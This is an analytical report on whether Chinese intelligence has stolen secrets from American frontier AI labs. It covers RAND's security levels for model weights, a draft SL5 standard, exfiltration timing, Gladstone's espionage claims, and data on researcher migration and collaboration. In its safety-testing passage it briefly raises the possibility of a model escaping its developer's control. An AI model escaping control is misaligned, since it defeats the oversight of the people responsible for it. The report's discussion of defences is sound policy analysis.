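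Seven years without a public case is weak evidence against a single well-hidden spy. It is stronger evidence against the suggestion that Chinese intelligence had "thoroughly" infiltrated Google's management or its labs, because a large group is harder to hide. If each spy had the same invented 2 per cent chance of exposure, the chance that all 200 would stay out of the news is under 2 per cent. The real chance could be much higher if the agencies that caught them kept the cases secret.

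## What security assessments say a state could steal

The court cases cover only thefts that somebody noticed. Security assessments estimate what an attacker could take from a lab, whether or not anyone noticed. Analysts list the routes to the lab's secrets, ask security experts and lab staff how likely different attackers are to succeed by each route, and judge which defences would stop them. The results are informed opinions about ability, so expert agreement that China could copy a model does not show that it has.

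### RAND's five levels

Most of these assessments use a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, which RAND (2024) published so that labs and governments could discuss security in the same terms. Its researchers interviewed 32 people, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and four independent experts who had worked at frontier labs. The others were security specialists from government and industry, and specialists in insider threats.

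The researchers sorted attackers into five classes, from amateurs to the few operations that the most capable states give top priority. They listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, including exploiting software flaws, bribery and a military takeover of the building. They included a method if they found a real case of its use, if most of the experts who commented expected it to emerge, or if several experts vouched for cases that are still secret.

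For each class of attacker, the experts helped score every route from 1 (barely feasible) to 5. The score roughly represents the chance that one operation would succeed against an average technology company with basic security. RAND did not calculate strict averages, because some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers. RAND assigned each defence to the lowest level at which attackers could plausibly use the route it blocks. Eight of the 38 routes were probably feasible only for states, so a company that worries only about criminals can ignore them.

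| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Ordinary commercial security products and a log of who opened what |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Few people with access, software that makes weights hard to copy, two independent layers of defence |
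| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on outgoing data, checks on investors, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters, eight independent layers |

A score describes a single operation, so it understates the danger from a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 10 per cent chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

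The experts largely agreed about amateurs and criminals but not about states. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The scale is therefore least reliable for states, the attackers most relevant to the question of national assets. The experts also disagreed about how many people can safely have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others thought cutting access that much was unnecessary or unworkable.

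RAND called SL5 "currently not possible". It judged that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model from the most capable states, and that some of the missing defences might take five years to develop. It also had reason to think its scores were too low, because many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew about never became public.

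### Where the labs stand

In 2024 RAND listed urgent steps that labs could mostly complete within about a year, such as keeping every copy of the model weights on a few monitored systems and giving fewer people access. It found that the labs had not fully taken these steps.

Outsiders have little evidence for judging progress since then. Lisa Thiergart, the first author of a draft standard for SL5, estimated in an undated talk, *Security*, that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with the most advanced perhaps starting on parts of SL4. She warned that nobody states these levels publicly. RAND's SL2 does not cover insiders, so if she was right, a typical lab could not yet count on stopping a dishonest employee, let alone a foreign intelligence service.

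Researchers who spoke to the consultancy Gladstone AI for *America's Superintelligence Project* likewise said that security had improved somewhat over the previous year but would not withstand an attack by a state. One security expert who works with the labs told Gladstone that reaching SL4 would take at least 18 months to two years and a "massive investment". By that estimate, a lab that started when the report came out in April 2025 could reach SL4 in October 2026 at the earliest.

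The labs may be slow partly because they would pay for the security while the whole country shared the benefit. In Ding and Dafoe's formula, such a side effect is one mark of a strategic asset. A former OpenAI researcher, who said he had no direct knowledge of executives' thinking, gave Gladstone a more cynical explanation. He guessed that they expected only a light penalty for bad security, but expected to lose their power if they fell behind in the race.

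*AI Security Priorities*, the research agenda published in July 2026, surveyed more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society about what to do next. They rated a national deterrence strategy most important, meaning clear government policies to discourage states from stealing or sabotaging AI. Sharing information about threats and incidents came second. The top ten also included hardware that protects weights while a model is running (fourth) and a tamper-proof module for storing them (eighth), but no proposal to exclude foreign staff.

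These leaders put deterrence first, which suggests they did not expect security measures alone to keep states out. But a threat of punishment works only if the victim notices the theft and can show who did it. The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI suggests this is difficult.

Three of the agenda's authors have a commercial interest in it because they work for Irregular, a company that tests AI labs' defences, and the leaders ranked specifications for such tests second for cost-effectiveness. The paper discloses this, and RAND had independent reviewers check for bias. The same people also work on many of the documents in this field. Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav, who co-wrote the 2024 RAND report, helped write the agenda, and several of the experts whom RAND thanked advised on the SL5 standard. Agreement among the three documents is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if three separate groups had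 written them.

### A draft standard for the highest level

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. A lab should be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, which requires starting early on buildings and chips that take years to design. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* explains the urgency by citing predictions that artificial general intelligence could arrive within one to three years.

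*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the group's first draft, assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts whose skills are years ahead of public knowledge, with years to carry out the operation and a budget of up to $1 billion. Its contributors include OpenAI's security chief, Anthropic's deputy security chief and Google DeepMind's security chief, who has since left. According to the draft, contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it.

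Under the draft, research is done on a network with no outside connection. The most sensitive models are kept within it in "weight enclaves", smaller isolated areas that run only software the lab has tested and approved. Each enclave must fit in a single building. Nobody works alone in the secure areas, and phones, cameras and microphones are banned there. A similar ban might have kept the recorder out of OpenAI's conference room if the lab had treated that room as a secure area.

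Hardware at the edge of each enclave also limits how much data can leave. Staff have to carry any data beyond that limit out on encrypted drives. This could be a serious problem for labs, which may want to train one model across several data centres that constantly exchange data. Thiergart and colleagues concede that such training may prove infeasible under their rules. They speculate that the sites might exchange drives once a day.

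The draft leaves some large problems open. Current AI chips lack some of the protections the draft requires and aren't designed to resist an attacker with physical access. Nobody knows how to reliably detect training data that an enemy has doctored, or whether even a doubly encrypted link between distant buildings would withstand an attack by a state. A private company may also be unable to vet its staff well enough without government help.

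### How long it takes to copy a model

A limit on outgoing data works because model weights are large. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. Dividing that size by the connection speed gives the time it takes to copy the weights. For comparison, the table includes the text of a ten-minute conversation, which is about nine kilobytes at 150 words a minute.

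| Speed of the connection | One-trillion-parameter model | Ten-minute conversation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | Less than a thousandth of a second |
| 10 megabits a second | 9 days | Less than a hundredth of a second |
| 0.25 megabits a second | About a year | About a third of a second |

A thief could finish overnight at the fastest speed, but at the slowest the theft would take a year even if nobody noticed it, and longer in practice because the stolen data would share the connection with legitimate traffic. Thiergart and colleagues value the limit because it still slows a theft when the other defences have failed.

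However, the limit has to leave room for the model's ordinary answers. Suppose a lab's researchers use a model that writes a total of 10,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes per token. A connection just fast enough for those answers would take about 290 days to carry the weights. A public service that writes a million tokens a second needs a connection a hundred times faster, which could carry the weights in under three days. The token counts are invented, but they illustrate why the method suits a model that stays inside the lab better than one with millions of customers. The SL5 draft acknowledges that the limit works only if a model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave. Some of the experts RAND consulted thought output limits were extremely useful and cheap, while others thought they were ineffective and ruinous for legitimate use.

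No practical limit on connection speed would stop an idea from leaving a lab. A connection so slow that a model's weights took a year to transmit would still carry a ten-minute conversation in a third of a second, and anyone who took part could walk out and repeat it. RAND restricted its study to weights partly for this reason. It judged a model's architecture, the design fixed before training begins, harder to protect than its weights because an engineer can remember it and many more employees need to know it.

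Current and former lab researchers told Gladstone that a single insight could let a rival train a frontier model ten times more efficiently, and that one expert could explain such an insight to another in ten minutes. *America's Superintelligence Project* illustrates the efficiency gain with a hypothetical training project whose cost falls from $10 billion to $1 billion.

The SL5 draft covers research methods as well as weights, mainly by isolating the whole research network and monitoring its users. These measures can stop someone from copying a document, but people can still remember what they have read.

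### Gladstone's claim that China already has the secrets

Gladstone's *America's Superintelligence Project* states that all American frontier labs are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", referring to the Chinese Communist Party. It advises readers to assume that the Chinese government already knows all the labs' algorithmic secrets and has passed them on to Chinese AI companies.

Gladstone investigated for a year. Its staff conducted interviews and, in November 2024, toured a data centre with former special forces operators. Arnold (War on the Rocks, 2025) credited the report with "extraordinary inside access", which he thought probably came from the firm's relationship with the federal government. But most of the people the report quotes are anonymous, and parts of the public version are redacted. There are good reasons for both, since a researcher who talks could lose his job and a detailed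 account of a weakness would help attackers. Even so, readers can't question the sources or tell whether two quotations come from the same person.

The claim that China has penetrated every lab relies heavily on the judgement of one former defence official with long experience in counter-intelligence. Gladstone assumes that China has all the secrets because they "clearly aren't hard for them to steal", but being able to steal them does not prove that China has done so. The assumption might be right, because a state with the means and a strong motive has probably tried. But Gladstone concedes in a footnote that it has no specific information about which Chinese companies received the secrets, though it names several likely ones, including Huawei and Alibaba.

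If true, some of Gladstone's other claims would be more serious than anything a court has established. Lab insiders told the firm during an earlier investigation that states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* reports that Gladstone also learned of an attack on a big American technology company's AI data centre in which the attackers stole intellectual property. Neither account identifies the company or what it lost. Other stories passed through several people before reaching the public. In The Washington Times (2024), for example, Edouard Harris of Gladstone described what an insider had told him about a conversation between an AI worker and a lab's security official.

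One allegation resembles Thiel's charge against DeepMind. A former senior intelligence official told Gladstone of secret cases in which China had acquired unpublished Google research and made it widely available to university students. He did not say which part of Google had produced the research or when. This claim would be easier to test than most, because if the research was that widely available, someone outside the intelligence agencies should be able to find a copy.

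Gladstone's best and most specific evidence about a lab's defences comes from a former OpenAI researcher. He said he knew of two weaknesses that together would have let someone reach and copy some of the company's most valuable secrets. By his account, staff reported both to managers, who left them unfixed for months, and he did not know whether anyone had fixed them since. Someone with access to OpenAI's internal records could check this account. Even if it is accurate, it would establish only that theft was possible.

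Gladstone also uses the Chinese lab DeepSeek to show how much ideas matter. It says three simple techniques in DeepSeek's V3 model made computing more than ten times as efficient. But DeepSeek published those techniques, as Gladstone acknowledges. If a Chinese lab can develop such methods itself, the progress of Chinese models is poor evidence that their makers stole from American labs. A continued Chinese lag would not rule out theft either, because a country with every secret could still fall behind for lack of chips.

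Gladstone regards Chinese pressure on researchers with relatives in China as a grave danger. It still wants any national project to vet and hire foreign researchers rather than exclude them, because so many of the best come from abroad.

### What a stolen model would be worth

RAND notes that the right level of security for a model depends partly on whether similar abilities are available elsewhere. A thief could use an open-weight model instead, so the value of stealing a model depends on how far open-weight models lag behind it. The lag was roughly five to ten months on AISI's hacking tests, but it could be shorter or longer for other work.

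A lag counted from a model's release misses the time the lab had the model to itself. A rough formula for the thief's head start over someone who waits for a free equivalent is:

Head start = open-weight lag + time the lab keeps the model private − time the theft takes

The last term runs from the day the lab finishes training to the day the thief has a working copy. If the lag is five months, the lab releases the model at once and the theft takes two months, the thief gains three months. If the lab keeps the model private for three months first, the thief gains six. But if a limit on outgoing data stretches the theft to nine months in that second case, the thief gets the copy a month after a comparable free model is available, and would have done better to wait and download that. A limit therefore only has to make copying take longer than free models take to catch up. For a one-terabyte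 model released immediately, with a five-month lag, that means limiting outgoing data to about 0.6 megabits a second.

The formula understates the risk when a lab withholds a model because it is dangerous. If the lab never releases the model and other developers are equally cautious, a free equivalent may never appear, and a thief could have an ability that nobody can buy or download. The ability to write the most severe browser exploits, which Kimi K3 lacked in July, is a partial example.

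A lab also cannot monitor how a thief uses a stolen model. Anthropic detected the GTG-1002 hackers because they were using its service, but it could not have watched a copy running on their own machines. RAND considers misuse of stolen weights "eminently feasible" for anyone who has the computing power and knows the model's architecture, which they may be able to work out from the weights. It estimated in 2024 that running a frontier model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

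The SL5 draft focuses mainly on a more valuable target, a model that can carry out AI research by itself. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a model to earn the lab more by doing internal research than by serving customers, so the lab would have less reason to release it. A thief could use it to develop a successor, and a head start of a few months might then grow instead of fading. How much it grew would depend on computing power, because a state with a tenth of the lab's chips could run only about a tenth as many copies of the model.

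A stolen training method keeps its value until a rival discovers it independently or somebody publishes it. Developers can release a model's weights without explaining how they trained it, so a method can stay secret even after free models have caught up with the model it produced. In Gladstone's hypothetical case, a thief who learned the method one month before a rival lab published it would save $9 billion only if he had a $10 billion training run to start that month.

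## What publication and career data show about cross-border research

Data on researchers' careers and joint papers help estimate what a lab would gain and lose by excluding foreigners. However, the data cover published research far better than the unpublished work a frontier lab most wants to protect.

### Where leading researchers come from

Most leading AI researchers in the United States come from abroad or studied there. *Voices of Innovation*, a 2023 study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, listed the top 100 authors at American institutions between 2010 and 2021 by number of AI papers, by citations, and by h-index, a score that combines the two. The three lists included 217 different people. At least 152 of them, or 70 per cent, had been born or educated outside the United States. China was the most common place of origin, with 50 researchers, followed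 by India with 14.

A rule against foreign persons would probably exclude far fewer than 70 per cent of such a group. CSET's category includes an American who took a master's degree in Britain, and CSET did not establish anyone's immigration status. Most of the foreign researchers were over 45 and had probably arrived before 2010, so many may since have become citizens or permanent residents, whom the rule would not cover. The rule would mainly affect younger researchers who have not yet gained either status.

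About three-quarters of the 217 worked at universities, so the study is an imperfect guide to frontier labs. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* points out that the labs do not publish figures on their own staff. But CSET's list of the most-cited researchers can be used to calculate a rough minimum for the share of industry researchers born or educated abroad. Of the 100 on the list, 61 worked in industry and 69 had been born or educated abroad. Even if all 39 outside industry were among the 69, the other 30 would be in industry, about half of the 61.

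The Transformer, the design behind modern language models, is a famous example of what immigrants have contributed. Google researchers published it in 2017, and six of its eight inventors were born outside the United States, according to *Trump’s Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent* (Kraus, 2025). Google gained from employing them, but so did every rival lab, because the company published the design itself rather than losing it to a leak. Barring foreigners would have deprived Google of some of the inventors.

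### MacroPolo's counts

MacroPolo, a think tank within the Paulson Institute, compared where researchers studied with where they worked, using a sample of papers accepted by NeurIPS, one of the most selective AI conferences. It treated the country of a researcher's first degree as their country of origin. The table combines MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) with workplace figures from Sheehan and Zhuang's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025). Sheehan also worked on the original tracker.

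| | NeurIPS 2019 | NeurIPS 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 675 authors of 175 papers | 867 authors of 186 papers |
| Took a first degree in China | 29% | 47% |
| Worked at an American institution | 59% | 42% |
| Worked at a Chinese institution | 11% | 28% |
| Worked outside their home country | 55% | 42% |

MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* gives a margin of error of 7 percentage points for each sample. A change between the two years is therefore unlikely to be due to chance only if it exceeds about 10 points, and every change in the table does.

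The number of authors at American institutions grew between 2019 and 2022 even though their share fell, because the conference accepted nearly twice as many papers in 2022. Scaling up the samples gives about 3,200 such authors in 2019 and 5,200 in 2022, counting people once for each paper. The figure for Chinese institutions rose faster, from about 600 to 3,500.

Later accounts of MacroPolo's work disagree because some use a doubtful source. Just Security credits MacroPolo with finding that 38 per cent of authors at recent conferences earned their first degree in China, and that 72 per cent of China-educated researchers work in the United States. Both numbers match "Version 3.0" of *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, which appears under MacroPolo's name on an archive site. The same site carries MacroPolo's notice that it has closed and will publish nothing new there.

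Version 3.0 also conflicts with the original data. It puts the share of China-educated researchers who worked in China in 2019 at 16 per cent, while Sheehan and Zhuang give 37 per cent. It claims to have identified who wrote 9,087 papers at three conferences but counts only 4,622 researchers, which is implausibly few when most AI papers have several authors. The 2019 and 2022 samples are safer to use, though they are now old. At NeurIPS 2025, China's Tsinghua University was the most common affiliation among authors, followed by Google, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*.

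### Who stays and who still comes

The number of Chinese researchers in America would be a reason for worry rather than comfort if they trained there and then went home. Sheehan and Zhuang checked whether they did by following up on the 100 people in the 2019 sample who had taken a first degree in China and worked at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had left for Chinese ones and 3 had gone elsewhere.

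If the United States had turned away all 100, it would have kept out the 10 researchers who left for China but lost the 87 who stayed. The country would have been better off only if the average returnee's time in America harmed it more than 8.7 times as much as the average stayer helped it.

The people who returned were not average, however. One of them, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and in 2023 founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. A single founder like Yang might matter more than dozens of other researchers. But only part of Moonshot's success can be attributed to the United States admitting him, because he had already graduated from Tsinghua and might have founded a good company anyway. Excluding the other researchers could also have helped China, since some of them would presumably have worked there instead.

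Other evidence on retention is mixed. Nine in ten Chinese citizens who completed AI doctorates in the United States through 2018 stayed for at least five years, according to CSET's *A U.S. Secret Weapon in A.I*. ICAS's *Coming Home* describes a more recent survey in which Chinese science and engineering students were about evenly split between staying and returning. ICAS, a think tank on US-China relations, contrasts this with a stay rate of 87 per cent a decade earlier. That comparison is between students' intentions and what earlier graduates did, and it covers many fields besides AI. The difference may still be an early sign of a change that a study of people who were established by 2019 would miss.

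There is more reason to worry about new arrivals. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* states that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, and by 80 per cent in the last year. The section behind this headline, however, measures net flow (arrivals minus departures), which fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025, as a twelve-month rolling average.

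Net flow can fall much faster than arrivals. Suppose 1,000 researchers arrive in one year and 700 leave, for a gain of 300. If 900 arrive the next year and 870 leave, the gain is 30, a drop of 90 per cent, even though arrivals fell by only 10 per cent. Stanford HAI's numbers therefore show that America's net gain has shrunk, but not whether fewer people are coming or more are leaving.

The figures are also of little use for studying China, because Zeki, the company that supplied them, tracks talent outside China. The United States still gained more people than it lost, and it had by far the most AI authors and inventors in this data, about 220,500, compared with 50,500 in India. Most other countries in the data had small gains or losses in 2025, so they do not seem to be absorbing the researchers that America no longer attracts. MacroPolo had already found in 2022 that more researchers were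 staying in their home countries.

American policy may be partly responsible. In a 2021 survey that Kraus cites, 69 per cent of AI researchers based in the United States called visa and immigration problems a serious obstacle to good research. But Chinese researchers also have much better opportunities at home than they did ten years ago, so easier visas might not bring back the earlier flow.

### How often Americans and Chinese write together

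American and Chinese researchers wrote more than 46,000 AI papers together over about a decade, more than any other pair of countries, according to Georgetown data cited by Jassem (2025) in *Chart of the week*. Yet AlShebli, Memon and colleagues call such collaboration "relatively rare" in *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together*. Both descriptions are fair because the two countries publish so much that a large number of joint papers can still be a small share of the total. That share depends on which papers an analyst includes in the total.

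Two older studies measure joint papers as a share of one country's papers. *Tracking developments in artificial intelligence research* uses American papers, and *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?* (2023) uses Chinese ones. Knight's analysis for WIRED magazine, *An analysis of 5,290 AI research papers at NeurIPS*, counted joint papers among all the papers NeurIPS accepted.

| Source | Papers counted | Written jointly by US and Chinese researchers |
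|---|---|---|
| *Tracking developments in artificial intelligence research* | American AI papers, 1991–2019 | 14% |
| *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?* | Chinese AI papers | Under 12% |
| Knight | All NeurIPS papers, 2024 | 134 of 4,497, or 3.0% |
| Knight | All NeurIPS papers, 2025 | 141 of 5,290, or 2.7% |

In Knight's counts, the number of joint papers rose by 5 per cent, but their share fell because the conference grew by 18 per cent. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) finds that the share of machine learning papers with authors in more than one country also fell between 2020 and 2024, and links the decline to less collaboration between China and the United States.

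Researchers who move between the United States and China account for much of the collaboration between the two countries. AlShebli and colleagues studied 5.4 million AI papers from 2000 to 2021 and found that scientists in China who had moved from the United States wrote 54 per cent of their later papers with someone in America, compared with 3 per cent for similar scientists in China who had not moved. Scientists who had moved from China to the United States wrote 42 per cent of their later papers with someone in China, compared with 1 per cent for similar scientists in the United States who had not moved. The movers had all published before they moved, so the study leaves out people who came to America as students and published their first paper there.

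China produced 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers in Stanford HAI's count for 2024, so an employer who hires a researcher from China may gain a useful link to research there through that person's network. Information could also flow back to China through the same link.

### Citations and causes

AlShebli and colleagues also compared the impact of joint papers with that of papers either country produced without the other, measuring impact by citations in a paper's first two years. To account for possible differences, such as joint papers having more experienced authors, they used matching, which pairs papers or people with similar recorded traits and compares their results. Joint papers had more impact than both the American and the Chinese papers throughout the period.

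Matching can only adjust for traits recorded in the data. Good researchers with a promising idea find it easier to attract a foreign partner, and they might have written a much-cited paper anyway. In a hypothetical example, strong teams always get 20 citations per paper and ordinary teams get 10, with or without a foreign partner. If strong teams write half of the joint papers but only a fifth of the others, joint papers average 15 citations and the others 12. Joint papers then get 25 per cent more citations, even though collaboration has no effect.

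Collaboration could also raise citations without improving the research, because a paper with authors in Beijing and Boston has two circles of colleagues who know about it and may cite it. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need to study a case where something unrelated to the quality of the work, such as a sudden change in travel rules, stopped some partnerships but not others.

Even if joint work produces better papers and so benefits both countries, the figures do not show which one gains more. One way to estimate this is to remove the joint papers and compare how much output each country loses. CSET's *Research Impact, Research Output, and the Role of International Collaboration* did this for all fields of science from 2010 to 2019 and found that China's partners lost disproportionately more of their output than China did.

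Part of that result simply reflects how many papers each country publishes. If two countries share 50 papers, deleting them removes a tenth of the output of a country with 500 papers, but only a twentieth of the output of one with 1,000. The method also assumes that the researchers would have written nothing in place of the deleted papers. It is reasonable evidence that China depends on joint work less than its partners do, but a poor guide to how much anyone would lose if the joint work stopped.

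### Papers with military-linked institutions

Critics of collaboration often count the papers that Western researchers write with institutions tied to China's military. An analyst collects the joint papers and checks each Chinese author's employer against a list. The total depends heavily on which institutions are on the list, because their military ties vary. The National University of Defense Technology is part of the Chinese armed forces, the "Seven Sons of National Defence" are civilian universities with close ties to the arms industry, and many other universities host a defence laboratory or two. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank that publishes a well-known tracker of these universities, grades them by risk instead of calling each one military or civilian.

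Classifying papers as military-linked by their authors' employers can miscount them. It would include a mathematician's paper on pure theory if she worked at an army university, but miss an engineer's paper on drones funded by an army contract if he worked at an ordinary one.

A US House of Representatives investigation in December 2025 found 2,000 Chinese citizens working in the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories and more than 4,000 papers written jointly with Chinese institutions, according to New Kerala's *US Senators Demand Ban on Chinese Citizens at National Labs* (2026), which relays an Epoch Times report. By the investigators' count, about half of the papers had a co-author with ties to China's military or its defence industry.

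The investigation's total includes papers from fields other than AI, such as quantum technology. The national laboratories are also not frontier AI labs. They do a great deal of open science, and some also design nuclear weapons. A count of joint papers cannot show whether any of the Chinese co-authors had any contact with the secret work.

In January 2026, eleven senators asked the energy secretary to ban Chinese citizens from the department's laboratories. They argued that Chinese law obliges every citizen to help the intelligence services, and that the department could not vet so many people. It had cleared about 3,200 Chinese nationals to work there in the 2024 fiscal year, not counting permanent residents. The law is a good reason to think that Beijing could pressure a researcher, especially one with family in China, but neither the law nor the paper counts show how often Beijing has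 done so.

In 2021 the British think tank Civitas, a critic of such collaboration, similarly reported that more than half of the 24 universities in the Russell Group, which includes Oxford and Cambridge, had current or past research relationships with Chinese universities or companies linked to the military. Such a relationship might be a large sponsored laboratory or a few papers, and it need not involve AI.

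A joint paper is public, so any transfer of secrets would happen while the partners are working on it. They exchange code and data, explain why earlier attempts failed, and sometimes train each other's students, but little of this appears in the paper. A count of joint papers is best read as a count of opportunities for such exchanges. It can help a university decide which partnerships to examine, but the examiner then has to find out what each side could see.

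### Microsoft Research Asia

Both sides can draw on the history of Microsoft Research Asia, which Bill Gates set up in Beijing in 1998. Its first head was Kai-Fu Lee, who much later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI, as Bucknall and colleagues (2025) note in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*

In 2015 four researchers at the laboratory published a way to train neural networks, the layered programs behind modern AI, with many more layers. Adding layers should have made a network more capable, but beyond a certain depth it became harder to train. The researchers added shortcuts that carry information past some of the layers, and could then train networks with more than a hundred layers. DeepMind used such networks in AlphaGo Zero, the successor to the program that beat Lee Sedol, and the Transformer relies on the same shortcuts. American and British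 labs thus came to rely on an idea from an American company's Beijing laboratory.

The authors' later careers support both arguments. Kaiming He moved to Facebook's AI laboratory in the United States. Jian Sun became chief scientist of Megvii, a Chinese facial-recognition company that the American government placed under export restrictions in 2019, citing its role in the surveillance of Muslims in Xinjiang. That year, the Financial Times reported that Microsoft's Beijing researchers had written three papers with people from the National University of Defense Technology. Some outside experts thought the work could help with surveillance.

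Microsoft's laboratory clearly helped China's AI industry, mostly by training people. This is a real harm, and counts of military-linked papers don't capture it, because someone can learn at Microsoft and then join a surveillance company without ever writing a paper with the army. Judging whether the harm outweighed the benefit would require knowing what those people would have done without the laboratory. Some might have gone to America, and others might have joined Chinese companies sooner.

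### What different kinds of joint work expose

The risk depends on what the partners can see and take away, so a single rule for all collaboration will be too strict for some projects and too loose for others.

| Joint work | What a partner may get before the public does | A proportionate safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Theory meant for publication | Drafts, failed ideas and the authors' explanations | Usually none beyond ordinary checks on the partner |
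| Research on shared data | Personal or commercial records | Remove sensitive records, or let the partner run an analysis without copying the data |
| Research on unreleased methods | Algorithmic secrets | Restrict the work to a few vetted people, or decline it |
| Safety testing | Access to a powerful model, or ways to make it do harm | Share the design of a test without sharing the model or the most dangerous results |

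Safety testing is the hardest kind of collaboration to judge. Rival countries both lose if a model helps terrorists or escapes its developer's control, so each has an interest in the other's models being safe. But a good test of whether a model can write exploits might also help a lab train a model to write them. The partners may also need to see how the model works inside.

Bucknall and colleagues consider whether cooperation on safety might advance dangerous abilities, reveal sensitive information or give a partner a chance to do harm. They find two areas that may be suitable for rivals to work on together. One is verification, meaning ways to check that a country is keeping an agreement, for example that it is not using a data centre to train a forbidden model. The other is shared protocols, such as a common procedure for handling an accident. Both can be useful without either side handing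 over its models.

Verification also suits cooperation between rivals because both sides have to trust the result. If one country designed the tools alone, the other would suspect that they contained a back door for spying. Joint design still carries a risk, because an inspector who can see enough of a data centre to check for cheating might also learn something about the methods used there. Bucknall and colleagues base their conclusions on the technical features of each kind of work, not on a record of past projects, so the conclusions are a sensible starting point but do not prove that such cooperation is safe.

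American and Chinese academics write some AI safety papers together, although most American work on the subject has no foreign co-author. Cooperation between the two governments has been far more limited. Testers don't need cooperation to evaluate open-weight models, so the British and American institutes could download Kimi K3 and test it without seeing any of Moonshot's private information.

### What labs no longer publish

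The leading labs have been publishing less for their own reasons, separate from the government debate over whom researchers may work with. Stanford HAI reports that developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and only 4 with fully open code. In 2020, about as many models had open code as did not. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size, amount of training data or training time for several of their largest models.

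In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing current and former researchers, reported that Google DeepMind, which had been unusually open, had made it harder to publish research. Papers on generative AI that the lab considered strategic would have to wait six months, and others faced stricter review. According to the newspaper, the lab wanted to protect its position against competitors. That motive is commercial, so the limits are not evidence that DeepMind had found spies or was following a government's wishes. But because they apply to every outsider regardless of nationality, they also keep the information from foreign states, at least for a while.

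A six-month delay could make a real difference to a rival, because the best open-weight model trailed closed ones by about five months on one hacking test. But the delay also holds back universities and smaller companies at home, and it makes whatever remains inside the lab more valuable to steal.

Less publishing also weakens the data on both sides of the argument. MacroPolo finds researchers through their conference papers, so it misses those who join a frontier lab and stop publishing. Counts of joint papers miss unpublished work. A fall in joint papers could mean that researchers in two countries have stopped working together, or only that their employers have stopped letting them publish.

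## What earlier controls on research did

The figures on careers and joint papers mostly describe research that governments left alone. One can compare conditions before and after the United States restricted research or researchers to see what happens when a government steps in. None of these episodes was a clean experiment, because wars, a pandemic and rivals' own efforts also affected the outcomes. The episodes also differ in how closely they resemble AI, depending largely on what a rival needed besides the knowledge itself in order to use it.

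### Nuclear secrecy in the 1940s

The Manhattan Project guarded its sites and told staff only what their own jobs required, a practice called compartmentalisation. These controls worked against Germany, whose leading physicists, interned in England, were astonished by the news of Hiroshima. They failed against the Soviet Union, whose agents received a detailed description of the plutonium bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist there, separately passed on information about it. The Soviet Union tested a close copy of the bomb on 29 August 1949.

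A ban on foreigners would have stopped Fuchs, who came with a British team, but not Hall, a native of New York. It would also have kept out two other members of that team, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, who had worked out in 1940 that a bomb might need so little uranium-235, a rare form of the metal, that an aircraft could carry the weapon.

Even with the design, the Soviet programme needed four more years after 1945, largely because it had to find uranium and build reactors and plants to turn it into plutonium. Historians commonly estimate that the spies saved it a year or two. In the 1960s the American weapons laboratory at Livermore tested how much design secrecy was worth by asking a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information. Within about three years they had a credible design, but they had no plutonium, which most states still find hard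 to get.

In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress also stopped the United States from sharing nuclear weapons information with Britain, an ally whose scientists had helped build the bomb. Britain tested its own bomb in October 1952, and the two countries resumed full cooperation in 1958. The law probably delayed the British bomb, but it also made Britain spend scarce money repeating work its own scientists had taken part in.

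Secrecy slowed the Manhattan Project. *Protecting America's S&T Ecosystem* (Donovan, 2026) retells the physicist Richard Feynman's story about Oak Ridge, the plant that separated uranium-235. The staff there knew too little nuclear physics to fix their own problems and risked a serious accident. Production recovered after Feynman and others persuaded the government to let them explain the physics. This is one man's recollection, told years later, but AI labs could face the same problem. Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks only dozens of people at a lab need the full details of a breakthrough, and the managers at Los Alamos presumably made a similar judgment about Oak Ridge.

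Donovan, a former White House official for research security, also cites Qian Xuesen, a co-founder of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In the 1950s the United States detained and then deported Qian because it feared that he supported the Chinese Communist Party. He went on to build China's missile and space programmes. China might have developed missiles without him, but expelling him gave it an expert with years of experience in American rocketry. A lab that dismisses a foreign researcher as a security risk likewise cannot take back what she knows.

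### The Corson report and the rule of 1985

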